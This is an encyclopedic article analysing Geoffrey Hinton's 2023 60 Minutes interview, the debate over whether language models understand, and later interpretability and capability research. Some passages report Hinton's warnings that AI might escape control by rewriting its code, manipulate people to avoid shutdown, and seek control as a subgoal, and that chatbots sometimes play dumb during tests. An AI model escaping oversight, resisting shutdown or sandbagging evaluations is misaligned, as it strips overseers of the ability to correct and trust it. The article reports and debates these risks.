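# Geoffrey Hinton's 60 Minutes interview of October 2023

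## What was said in the broadcast, and by whom

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who has worked for about fifty years on neural networks, software in which training adjusts the connections between simple units arranged in layers. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grew out of that work. On 8 October 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a 13-minute interview in which Hinton told the correspondent Scott Pelley that these systems understand, may come to reason better than people, and might take over.

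Hinton began on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when almost nobody thought software could mimic a brain, and his doctoral adviser told him to drop the idea before it ruined his career. In 2013 Google bought the company he had built with two of his students for $44 million, as Prakash recounted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest thing to a Nobel, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. (Pelley dated it to 2019, the year of the ceremony.)

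Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he was leaving Google, where by then he worked part-time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The *New York Times* broke the story, and some readers thought he had quit to attack Google. He corrected them the same day in a tweet, which Neowin reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers without weighing the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Two days later he told a conference audience that he was also leaving because of his age and because he no longer believed, as he long had, that computer models were less powerful than brains, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In March 2023 he had told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20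 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less.

The interview opened a special 90-minute edition of *60 Minutes*, ahead of a profile of General Mark Milley. CBS's log, *Public Affairs Broadcasts October 2023*, lists Aaron Weisz as the interview's producer, and CBS's *Episode Guide* lists the edition as the fourth of season 56. The programme averaged about 7.5 million viewers over the 2023–24 season, according to Statista's *Ranking of non-scripted TV shows on CBS in the United States* (2024), and the edition a week after Hinton's drew 7.3 million, according to Adweek. Neither figure is for the 8 October broadcast.

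The transcript now online, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, is from an updated version that CBS showed in June 2024. Pelley's narration differs from the captions of the 2023 video, 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*. In the captions, Hinton is 75 and "recently retired", and a visit to Google's laboratory took place "this past April". In the transcript, he is 76 and "retired", and the visit was "last year". Hinton's own answers match, except for a filler word or two, up to the house-painting riddle he set for GPT-4. A companion article that CBS published in 2023 has the same sentences as the transcript for his closing answers on safety and takeover.

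### How a network learns

In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton summed up the brain for David Remnick by saying that neurons get inputs and, if they get enough, "they go ping". A unit in an artificial network does something similar with arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A weight is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and the network learns by changing its weights.

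To explain that process, Pelley showed robots playing football in Google's London laboratory, a project Hinton did not work on. The robots' makers had told them to score but had not programmed them to play, so they had to work out how. Pelley said that when a robot scores, a message goes back down through the layers, marking the pathway as right. Correct connections then get stronger and wrong ones weaker, he said, and "by trial and error, the machine teaches itself".

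That treats two different things as one. In reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, the robot tries movements and gets a reward when it scores a goal. Training then makes the movements that preceded the reward more likely. No one has to know the right movement in advance, but the reward is a single number that doesn't indicate which of the many connections helped produce the goal.

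Backpropagation, the method most closely linked with Hinton's name, calculates how much the error at a network's output would change if the weight of each connection rose slightly. This quantity is called the weight's gradient. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer to the first, and this is what Pelley's account calls a "message".

Take one connection with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the unit that feeds it is putting out 0.4, and the error would rise by 0.5 for each unit of extra input to the unit at the receiving end. The gradient is the product of the two, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Training then moves the weight a small step against the gradient, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1:

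new weight = 0.5 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.48

The error on this example should fall by roughly 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004, which is tiny. Training repeats the step across all the weights and a vast number of examples. To reach the layer below, the method multiplies the receiving unit's 0.5 by the old weight, also 0.5, and hands 0.25 back to the sending unit as this connection's share of the blame. (A full calculation also multiplies by the slope of each unit's response, here taken as 1.)

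This does not mark a connection as correct or wrong. If the next example gave the same connection a gradient of −0.3, its weight would go back up from 0.48 to 0.51.

Engineers often combine trial and error with backpropagation. For example, a robot's attempts produce a score, and backpropagation uses that score to adjust the network's weights. A language model needs no trial and error in the first and largest phase of its training, because the text already contains the next word. The less probability the network gave that word, the larger the error. Developers use trial and error later, when they reward some answers over others.

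Pelley objected that the technology was designed by people, so people must know how it works. "No, it wasn't," Hinton replied. He said people designed the learning algorithm, which is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. In the example above, people wrote the rule that changed 0.5 to 0.48, but they did not choose the trillion or so weights that the rule eventually produces. They can learn rather little about how the network works by reading those weights.

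### Hinton's answers, in order

Some of what Hinton told Pelley was flat assertion and some was barely a forecast. The table follows the order of the broadcast.

| Subject | Hinton's words | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether humanity knows what it is doing | "No" | Flat |
| AI systems understand | "Yes"; later, of GPT-4, "definitely" | Flat |
| They are intelligent | "Yes" | Flat |
| They have experiences and make decisions based on them | "In the same sense as people do, yes" | Flat |
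| They are conscious now | "I don't think they're conscious" | Hedged denial; they "probably" lack much self-awareness |
| They will be conscious | "Oh, yes" | Firm, but dated only "in time" |
| People will be the second most intelligent beings | "Yeah" | Firm, no date |
| They learn better than the human mind | "I think they may be, yes" | Tentative |
| They could get loose by rewriting their own code | "might escape control" | A possibility |
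| They could talk people out of switching them off | "They will be able to manipulate people" | Firm prediction |
| They will reason better than people in five years | "may well" | Probable |
| AI reads medical images as well as radiologists | "already comparable" | Flat |
| AI designs drugs | "It already is designing drugs" | Flat |
| A whole class of people could lose their work | Named as a risk | No odds given |
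| There is a path to safety | "I can't see a path that guarantees safety" | An admission of ignorance |
| AI might take over from humanity | "That's a possibility" | No odds given |
| What comes next | "there's enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next" | Open |

Several of Hinton's firmest statements are one-word replies to propositions that Pelley framed. In his opening sentence, Hinton said that we "may" have things more intelligent than us. A minute later Pelley asked whether human beings would be the second most intelligent beings on the planet, and Hinton said "Yeah", though no one had argued in between for dropping the "may".

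Where Hinton did give an argument, it sometimes supported less than he claimed. He based the idea that machines may learn better than people on a count of connections. He argued that the biggest chatbots of the time had about a trillion and a brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more. This suggests a better way of getting knowledge into each connection, but it leaves out how much the chatbot had to read. Hinton had told an audience in May that these models take in far more data than any one person can. A learner that needs vastly more examples is better in one respect and worse in another, so he was about right to say only that machines "may" learn better.

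Pelley asked why AI systems would want to take over, meaning gain a control over human affairs that people cannot take back. Hinton answered that he was not saying it would happen, and that it was not clear we could stop them ever wanting to. He did not explain why they might want to. He had given a reason in May, at the conference that Brown covered. He said there that sooner or later someone will let these systems set their own subgoals, intermediate aims adopted because they help with a larger one, and that more control is a useful subgoal for almost anything. The argument does not assume that the systems are malicious, and the word "malevolent" was Pelley's. Viewers of the broadcast heard the conclusion without this reasoning, and might reasonably have wondered why the systems would want control.

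CBS also changed the claim when it titled the video *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. Only the quoted words are Hinton's. The added condition is reassuring because it implies that responsible development would be enough to prevent a takeover, but he had told Pelley that he could see no path that guaranteed safety. Two days after the broadcast, Fortune (2023) described the labour market as his biggest worry at the time, though on the programme he had merely named it first when Pelley asked about risks.

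CBS News' companion article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, includes one quotation that is not in the broadcast and is milder in tone. Hinton said people should feel "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread", because it is best to be careful with such things. The article also spells out his worry that there may not be enough new jobs to replace the lost ones. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told a Senate hearing in May that the technology could "go quite wrong", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wanted philosophers and social scientists involved as well as engineers. It is a little more explicit than the transcript about Hinton's view that the systems could already reason, though not as well as people.

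### What only Pelley said

Four points often attributed to the interview appear only in Pelley's narration. Pelley said that Hinton had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good, that Hinton thought it was time for experiments to understand AI and for government regulation, and that Hinton wanted a world treaty to ban military robots. He also compared Hinton with Robert Oppenheimer. The list of nearer dangers (fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots) also comes from Pelley's narration.

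Hinton's statements elsewhere support most of this paraphrase. In a telephone call on the morning of his Nobel Prize, which Nobel Prize Outreach published as *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said that governments could force the big companies to spend far more of their resources on safety research. That is narrower than "impose regulations" and does not amount to a call to stop development. In May 2023 he had dismissed a six-month pause as "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported, and tweeted that development should continue with comparable resources going into safety. He was not entirely consistent, because that same week he also said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

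Hinton's own words about military robots were gloomier than the narration. He told reporters in Stockholm in December 2024, "There isn't going to be any regulation there," according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He could still want a treaty while expecting none.

"He reminded us of Robert Oppenheimer," Pelley said, describing the physicist who built the atomic bomb and then campaigned against the hydrogen bomb. The comparison appears to be Pelley's own. He used Oppenheimer as a figure of remorse, but Hinton had previously cited him to excuse continuing his own work. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, Hinton would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. He had stopped saying so by May 2023, according to the *Times* passage that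 Hasnain excerpted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023). The comparison came up again when Hinton won the Nobel, in a Fortune (2024) article that grouped him with Oppenheimer and Einstein and quoted his line to CBS about having no guaranteed path to safety.

### Regret

The phrase "no regrets" in Pelley's October narration seemed inconsistent with newspaper reports from May. The *Times* had reported that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, and Prakash's headline left out the "part". Hinton denied the regret at about the same time.

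Hinton has since explained his regret. In October 2024, in remarks quoted by Firstpost, he distinguished two kinds: guilt over something you should not have done, and regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but which may not end well. He said his was the second kind. Two months later in Stockholm, he added that he wished he had thought about safety earlier. In a December 2025 interview, reported in Sun's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025), he said that with the same knowledge he would do the same thing, but that AI was coming faster than expected, there might not be time to learn to coexist with it, and "in that sense" he regretted it a bit.

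In November 2026, Hinton told Robert Booth of the *Guardian* that it might turn out to be true that "we would have been better off never developing it". TechRadar put the remark in the headline of *It might be that we would have been better off* the next day.

None of this means Hinton has contradicted himself about the decision. A person can regret losing a sensible bet without thinking it was foolish to make, and Hinton has said consistently since 2024 that the research was reasonable given what he knew at the time. He has also offered a separate excuse, that his part made little difference. In 2023 he said somebody else would have done the work, and in 2025 he said that without him things might have come "a week or two" later. That excuse is relevant to how much blame he deserves, but not to whether the world is better for having AI.

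Hinton does seem to have changed his view on that last point. Pelley gave AI's potential for good as the reason Hinton had "no regrets", but by 2026 Hinton was openly wondering whether the outcome would be worth having. It is hard to tell how much his view changed, because the 2023 statement is in Pelley's words and Hinton qualified the 2026 one with "might".

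## The arguments and demonstrations offered for machine understanding

Hinton closed the broadcast by saying that "these things do understand", and that people need to think hard about the future because they do. Within days Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who has criticised neural networks for three decades, published the transcript with his own objections written in, as though he had been a third person in the room. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, then wrote his replies into Marcus's version in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*

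### Predicting the next word

A chatbot writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Its network gives a probability to each possible next piece, and the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Critics call this glorified auto-complete. Hinton accepted the description, but he called it "crazy" to conclude that the systems are not intelligent, because "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences".

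A text might describe a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, say that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and ask how to have every room white in two years. If it continues "So the only rooms that need painting are the", the next word should be "blue". A table of the words that usually follow "are the" would not help predict it. A network that gives "blue" a high probability has either done something equivalent to working out the answer or encountered the puzzle in training.

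Marcus thought that familiarity with similar text could explain most of what the models do. With a large enough database, he wrote, you can do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He said he could do this in Ancient Greek without understanding the language. Downes replied that the models do not work this way, and Marcus had granted, a few lines after making the argument, that they "aren't just looking things up".

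The arithmetic supports Downes. If a writer has ten reasonable choices at each word, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-word sentences, while the largest training sets hold about 10¹³ words. Almost every long sentence is therefore new, and its nearest match may differ in the word that matters. Looking up similar sentences might predict the next word passably, but Hinton was talking about predicting it "really accurately".

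Marcus still had a narrower and better objection, that good prediction does not *necessarily* imply understanding. How much this weakens Hinton's argument depends on what "understand" means, and the two men meant different things by it.

Hinton thinks understanding a sentence means finding meanings for its words that fit together. The Perimeter Institute reported an example he gave at a symposium: "She scrummed him with the frying pan." Most people can roughly guess what she did, though they have never seen the verb. He also likes to cite a tiny language model he built in 1985, which he says unified two theories of meaning, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. One theory treats a word's meaning as a bundle of features, and the other defines it by the word's relations to other words. The model had only 112 training examples and gave each word six numbers,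 as he explained in the May 2023 talk transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. Training adjusted those numbers until they predicted the next symbol, so the model learned whatever features reproduced the relations between words.

Marcus wanted more than this, namely systems that can reason flexibly and reliably about things they have not encountered before. Downes objected that early rule-based programs got their facts right and reasoned correctly, yet nobody credited them with understanding. He added that his cat understands plenty without reasoning very well.

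GPT-4 did understand in Hinton's sense. Marcus nearly conceded this in his early 2024 essay, *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, when he wrote that such models might have "some shallow level of understanding". Whether a model understands in Marcus's sense depends on how well it handles unfamiliar problems, and the answer can change with each new model.

Much of Marcus's evidence is dated because it concerned the chatbots of 2023. He cited one that had invented a vote making Liz Cheney Speaker of the House, and others that answered that two pounds of feathers weighed less than one pound of bricks. Some could learn that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Pfeiffer and still fail to identify Mary Pfeiffer's son, a failure especially relevant to Hinton because his 1985 model was about family relationships. Marcus called the systems "utterly incapable" of checking facts. These complaints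 were fair at the time, but chatbots now search the web and run code to check their answers. Downes's excuse that language models "can't even look stuff up on the web" no longer holds either. The logical objection about prediction remains relevant because it applies to any model.

Marcus also used the phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The phrase describes a language model as stringing words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. Marcus thought it captured the "unreliable mimicry" he saw. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton called it a "crazy idea" that the models are *just* stochastic parrots.

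Hinton answered Marcus by name in a Toronto lecture, apparently the one that the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* dates to 27 October 2023. He said that people make things up all the time too, and that this is properly called confabulation. He gave Marcus as an example, saying Marcus had made up a story about networks pasting together text from the web. Hinton said the networks could not be doing that because they store weights and no text.

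Marcus replied that he had meant pasting only as an analogy, and that a model's weights can effectively store text. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* had presented a hundred examples of ChatGPT reconstructing long passages from its articles. Marcus also said that people rarely make things up entirely, whereas one chatbot's output included the false claim that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta.

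Marcus was right that a network that can reproduce a newspaper article has effectively stored it, though this doesn't show that it produces everything else by copying. Hinton's comparison with human errors shows that a system can say false things and still understand. Marcus answered that human mistakes come from different mechanisms, since one kind of behaviour can have many causes. But for the same reason, a model's mistakes are a poor guide to how it gets things right. Experiments that look inside models are better evidence than either man's anecdotes.

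### The house-painting riddle

Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle about a house whose rooms are painted white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. The white rooms can stay as they are, and the yellow rooms will turn white at least a year before the deadline. Only the blue rooms need paint. White is the obvious choice, but yellow would also work if he applied it during the first year.

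GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, which is correct. The answer included two reasons for not painting the yellow rooms white: doing so would waste resources, which is also correct, and the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. The second reason was the weakest part of the answer, because yellow paint under a white coat would itself be turning white. A mismatch is more likely if he follows GPT-4's advice, because some rooms will then have fresh white paint and others faded yellow.

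CBS News presented this as a test, but Hinton already knew when he showed it to Pelley that GPT-4 could pass it. In May he had told his audience that GPT-4 had advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow, "not the natural solution but it works". So GPT-4 had solved the riddle at least twice, in two different ways, which is more impressive than giving the same answer twice.

A single success shows that a system can solve such a riddle, but not how often it does. Even one success is informative, because Hinton said in May that such common-sense reasoning had been very hard for symbolic AI, the older kind built from explicit rules. But a system that solved such riddles half the time would still get two out of two a quarter of the time, and viewers could not know about other attempts. Marcus accused Hinton and Pelley of confirmation bias for ignoring the many failures that other researchers had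 collected.

Two months before the broadcast, Konstantine Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems and came away highly sceptical, as he reported in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023). A user called owenversteeg wrote on a web forum that GPT-4 had passed every one of the paper's problems that they tried, with no special prompting. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the same question can get different answers on different days, so failures can mislead as easily as successes. In another interview in 2025, GPT-4 got a simple riddle wrong, and Hinton said, "It surprises me it still screws up on that" (Business Today, 2025). Users then reported that newer OpenAI models answered it correctly.

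A single success also doesn't rule out that the puzzle was in GPT-4's training text. CBS said Hinton devised it, and he presented it as his own in May. It is unclear whether he took it from Hector Levesque, a Toronto computer scientist known for designing tests of common sense. GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021, so a riddle Hinton made up in 2023 would have been new to it, though the text could have included similar ones.

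Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured how much familiarity can matter. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine language models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 human volunteers averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

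Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that recall interfered with reasoning. The researchers ran all nine models without the modes in which they work through a problem before answering, so the scores don't reflect the models' best performance. Even without these modes, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided being misled by the originals.

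Hinton could have altered his own riddle in the same way, by making white paint fade to yellow within a year. Painting right away would then be pointless, and he should wait until just before the deadline and paint every room white. If GPT-4's answer had still been to start with the blue rooms, viewers would have learned that it was following the puzzle's general form and ignoring the changed detail.

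### The baby shoes

Pelley offered the other demonstration, in which CBS gave Google's chatbot Bard the six words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." In Bard's story, a husband whose wife is infertile passes the shoes on to a stranger, who takes comfort in them after a miscarriage. In response, Pelley said he was rarely speechless.

Marcus was also speechless, but because the six words are a very old short story, sometimes attributed to Hemingway, for which he counted about 21 million Google hits. He called Bard's effort parroting and theft of intellectual property. Downes pointed out that the six words were the prompt, not the output, and that nobody had shown that Bard copied anything.

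Downes was right that there was no evidence for the charge of theft. But CBS picked a poor prompt for a test of invention. People have explained and expanded those six words for decades, and most would think first of infertility and miscarriage. The broadcast showed that Bard could write a coherent and touching story on request. CBS would have needed several stories from openings nobody had used before to find out how often Bard could do this and how much of the plot was its own.

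### A trillion connections against 100 trillion

Hinton's argument from the number of connections depends on how much the chatbot knows. In May 2023 he guessed that GPT-4 knew a thousand times as much as a person. *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea* (Lofthouse, 2024) reported that he raised this to thousands of times in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024. Nobody has measured the difference. If GPT-4 had a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

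The brain, however, gains much more knowledge from each example. A child who hears 10 million words a year, a generous estimate, has heard 100 million by age ten. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 300 billion word fragments, or roughly 225 billion words. It has not published a figure for GPT-4, but Meta trained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on about 15 trillion fragments.

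| Learner | Words taken in | Compared with the child |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged ten | about 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 | about 225 billion | about 2,000 times |
| Llama 3 | about 11 trillion | about 100,000 times |

If a model knew a thousand times as much as a person after reading 2,000 times as many words, it learned half as much per word. If it read 100,000 times as many words, it learned a hundredth as much per word. This comparison is rough, because a child also learns by looking at and touching things, and a ten-year-old knows less than an adult.

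Hinton gave the example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and will notice trends that a doctor with a thousand patients cannot. This advantage comes from seeing more patients and doesn't imply that the doctor learns more from each one. In later talks, Hinton has described a similar trade-off, in which a brain has far more connections than a neural network but far less experience to learn from.

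Marcus objected that the two kinds of connection are not comparable, because the brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and the type matters, whereas chatbots have nothing like this. Downes thought the two kinds of connection were the same sort of thing and that only the connections mattered. Marcus's point makes the ratio of 100 to 1 fairly meaningless, but it doesn't obviously strengthen the case for the brain. If each connection in the brain can do more, it is even more surprising that the network stores so much. Hinton's argument is weakened more by the fact that much of the brain handles seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and so is not available for storing facts.

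Hinton made a better argument in May, which CBS did not broadcast. Ten thousand copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns what all the others learned. People can't do that. Brown reported him saying that someone who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly and painfully. This advantage does not depend on counting connections, or on whether a network learns more than a child from a single sentence. In a later conversation with Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the thought that digital intelligence "might just be better" than the brain's analog kind had made him nervous in early 2023.

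### Experience and consciousness

Pelley asked whether the systems "have experiences of their own" and can make decisions based on them. Hinton said, "In the same sense as people do, yes," but added that they were probably not conscious. Marcus thought this was a plain contradiction. Downes defended Hinton's position, saying that a fly has experiences in the same way a human does, through patterns of activation in its neural network, yet we wouldn't call a fly conscious.

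Hinton's wording gives Downes's defence a little support. Hinton denied only that the systems were conscious "in that sense", meaning that they lacked much self-awareness, and an animal might have experiences without being aware of itself. Marcus was using "conscious" for having any experience at all. Pelley's question was also loose, because "experience" can mean what someone has been through, as with an experienced driver, or what something feels like. Nobody disputes that a trained network has experience in the first sense. But Downes's defence also weakens Hinton's claim. If having an experience is nothing more than having a pattern of activation, then Hinton's startling answer means only that the systems have patterns of activation, as every neural network does.

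Hinton had a fuller theory, and three months before the broadcast his lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023) already addressed whether models understand what they are saying. He thinks most people wrongly picture subjective experience as an inner theatre that only the person having the experience can see. On his account, someone who reports seeing pink elephants is saying how their senses are misleading them, by describing what the world would have to contain for their senses to be right.

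Hinton's usual example is a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to one side of an object that is straight ahead. When told about the prism, it says that the object is really straight ahead, but that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton says that the chatbot is using the words "subjective experience" just as people do, and that the words don't refer to anything further.

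To persuade people that they could be so wrong about a familiar phrase, Hinton argues that they are also wrong about "horizontal" and "vertical". If a large number of rods pointed in random directions, most people would guess that about as many lie within one degree of vertical as within one degree of horizontal. In fact, about 115 times as many lie near horizontal, because a horizontal rod can point in any compass direction while there is only one vertical direction. The share near horizontal is sin 1°, or about 0.017, and the share near vertical is 1 − cos 1°, or about 0.00015. So people can use a word successfully with a bad theory of it, but it doesn't follow that Hinton's own theory of experience is a good one.

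The main philosophical objection is that Hinton's theory leaves out feeling. In *Doing and Feeling*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad holds that a conscious state is one that it feels like something to be in. A burglar alarm or a chatbot can inspect its own internal states without feeling anything, in which case it is no more sentient than most other things in the universe. Harnad would ask whether it felt like anything for the robot to be fooled by the prism. Hinton denies that there is any such extra fact. The robot's behaviour cannot settle the disagreement, because both men would expect it to say the same words.

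In 2023 Hinton told Pelley that AI systems would become conscious "in time". At a Toronto event in June 2025 he described them as "quite close" to humans (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*). His former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, rated them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". A year later Hinton told Alex Kantrowitz, "I believe they're already conscious" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). As evidence, he said that chatbots sometimes play dumb during tests or ask whether someone is testing them. Researchers then write that the chatbot was "aware" of the test, which Hinton said means "conscious" in everyday speech.

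Hinton's position is at least consistent, since in 2023 he did not call the systems conscious because he thought they lacked self-awareness, and he now thinks they have it. But his argument depends heavily on the word "aware". People also say that a car is aware of the lane markings, without supposing that it feels anything. Kantrowitz describes critics who make a similar point, that a model can recognise a test without any inner experience. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has compared belief in conscious chatbots to being fooled by a very convincing deepfake. He argues that no detail of what we observe is convincing evidence unless we also consider the context, which here is a system trained on an enormous amount of writing by conscious people.

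## Experiments on reasoning, persuasion and the effect of such warnings

### Tracing a network's steps

Marcus's best objection to Hinton's next-word argument was that a system can predict well without understanding. Researchers can now trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, alter one of them, and see whether the answer changes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. They used it to map which features promoted which others as it produced an answer. The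 map describes the stand-in, so they checked it by turning features up or down in Claude itself.

In one test, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, so Claude was not improvising the rhyme at the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude write towards "habit" instead. The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

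Claude still produced one word at a time, so "auto-complete" remains a fair description of its output. But here it also looked beyond the next word, which critics infer a system that works this way cannot do.

A second test checked whether Claude was reasoning or recalling a memorised answer. Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is hard to explain unless Claude was working out the state first. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so reasoning and association both contributed to the original answer.

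Hinton told Pelley that once a network gets really complicated, people know no more about what happens inside it than inside a brain. That is now slightly too pessimistic. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned words in only about half of the poems, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable substitute for examining its workings. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one instead.

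Models other than Claude also plan ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 openly available models, using 1,050 lines of rhyme and 500 questions. A model about to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first, and the study found signs of the answer inside the models by the end of the question. The researchers could change the planned word by adding the average difference between two targets to a model's internal activity.

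*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested seven models on 32 concepts, is the best evidence on Marcus's side. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but did much worse when they then had to recognise, produce or edit examples of a concept they had just defined. An exam that asks only for definitions therefore can't show whether these models can apply a concept, though it can work for people, because someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one.

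The study is from June 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its findings are compatible with the work on Claude, because a system can plan a rhyme and still misapply a definition. Together the experiments support both Hinton's claim that prediction can involve real inference and Marcus's complaint that a good answer to one question did not reliably mean a good answer to the next.

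### Reasoning better than people by October 2028

Hinton said AI "may well" reason better than people in five years, which would be October 2028. He didn't say which people or what sort of reasoning, and experimental results so far depend heavily on both.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert would take on tasks the model is expected to complete half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that it was up to 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested in coding and optimisation.

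A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, so the figure does not mean that it can be left alone for that long. The figure is also inexact. METR (2026) acknowledged in January 2026 that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its earlier set and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

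Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the early part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but it doesn't account for the recent part, because today's horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

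If the doubling continued until October 2028, the horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such extrapolations already fail in practice. Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with the lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work, both at 80% reliability. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His criticism applies mainly to using the trend to predict performance at real jobs, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to define.

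A mathematical proof has no such vagueness, and the forecast has come true early for finding proofs. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that the proof was found using Claude and written for the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Hinton's painting riddle might have resembled something in GPT-4's training text, but Claude had no earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, because generations of mathematicians had failed to find one.

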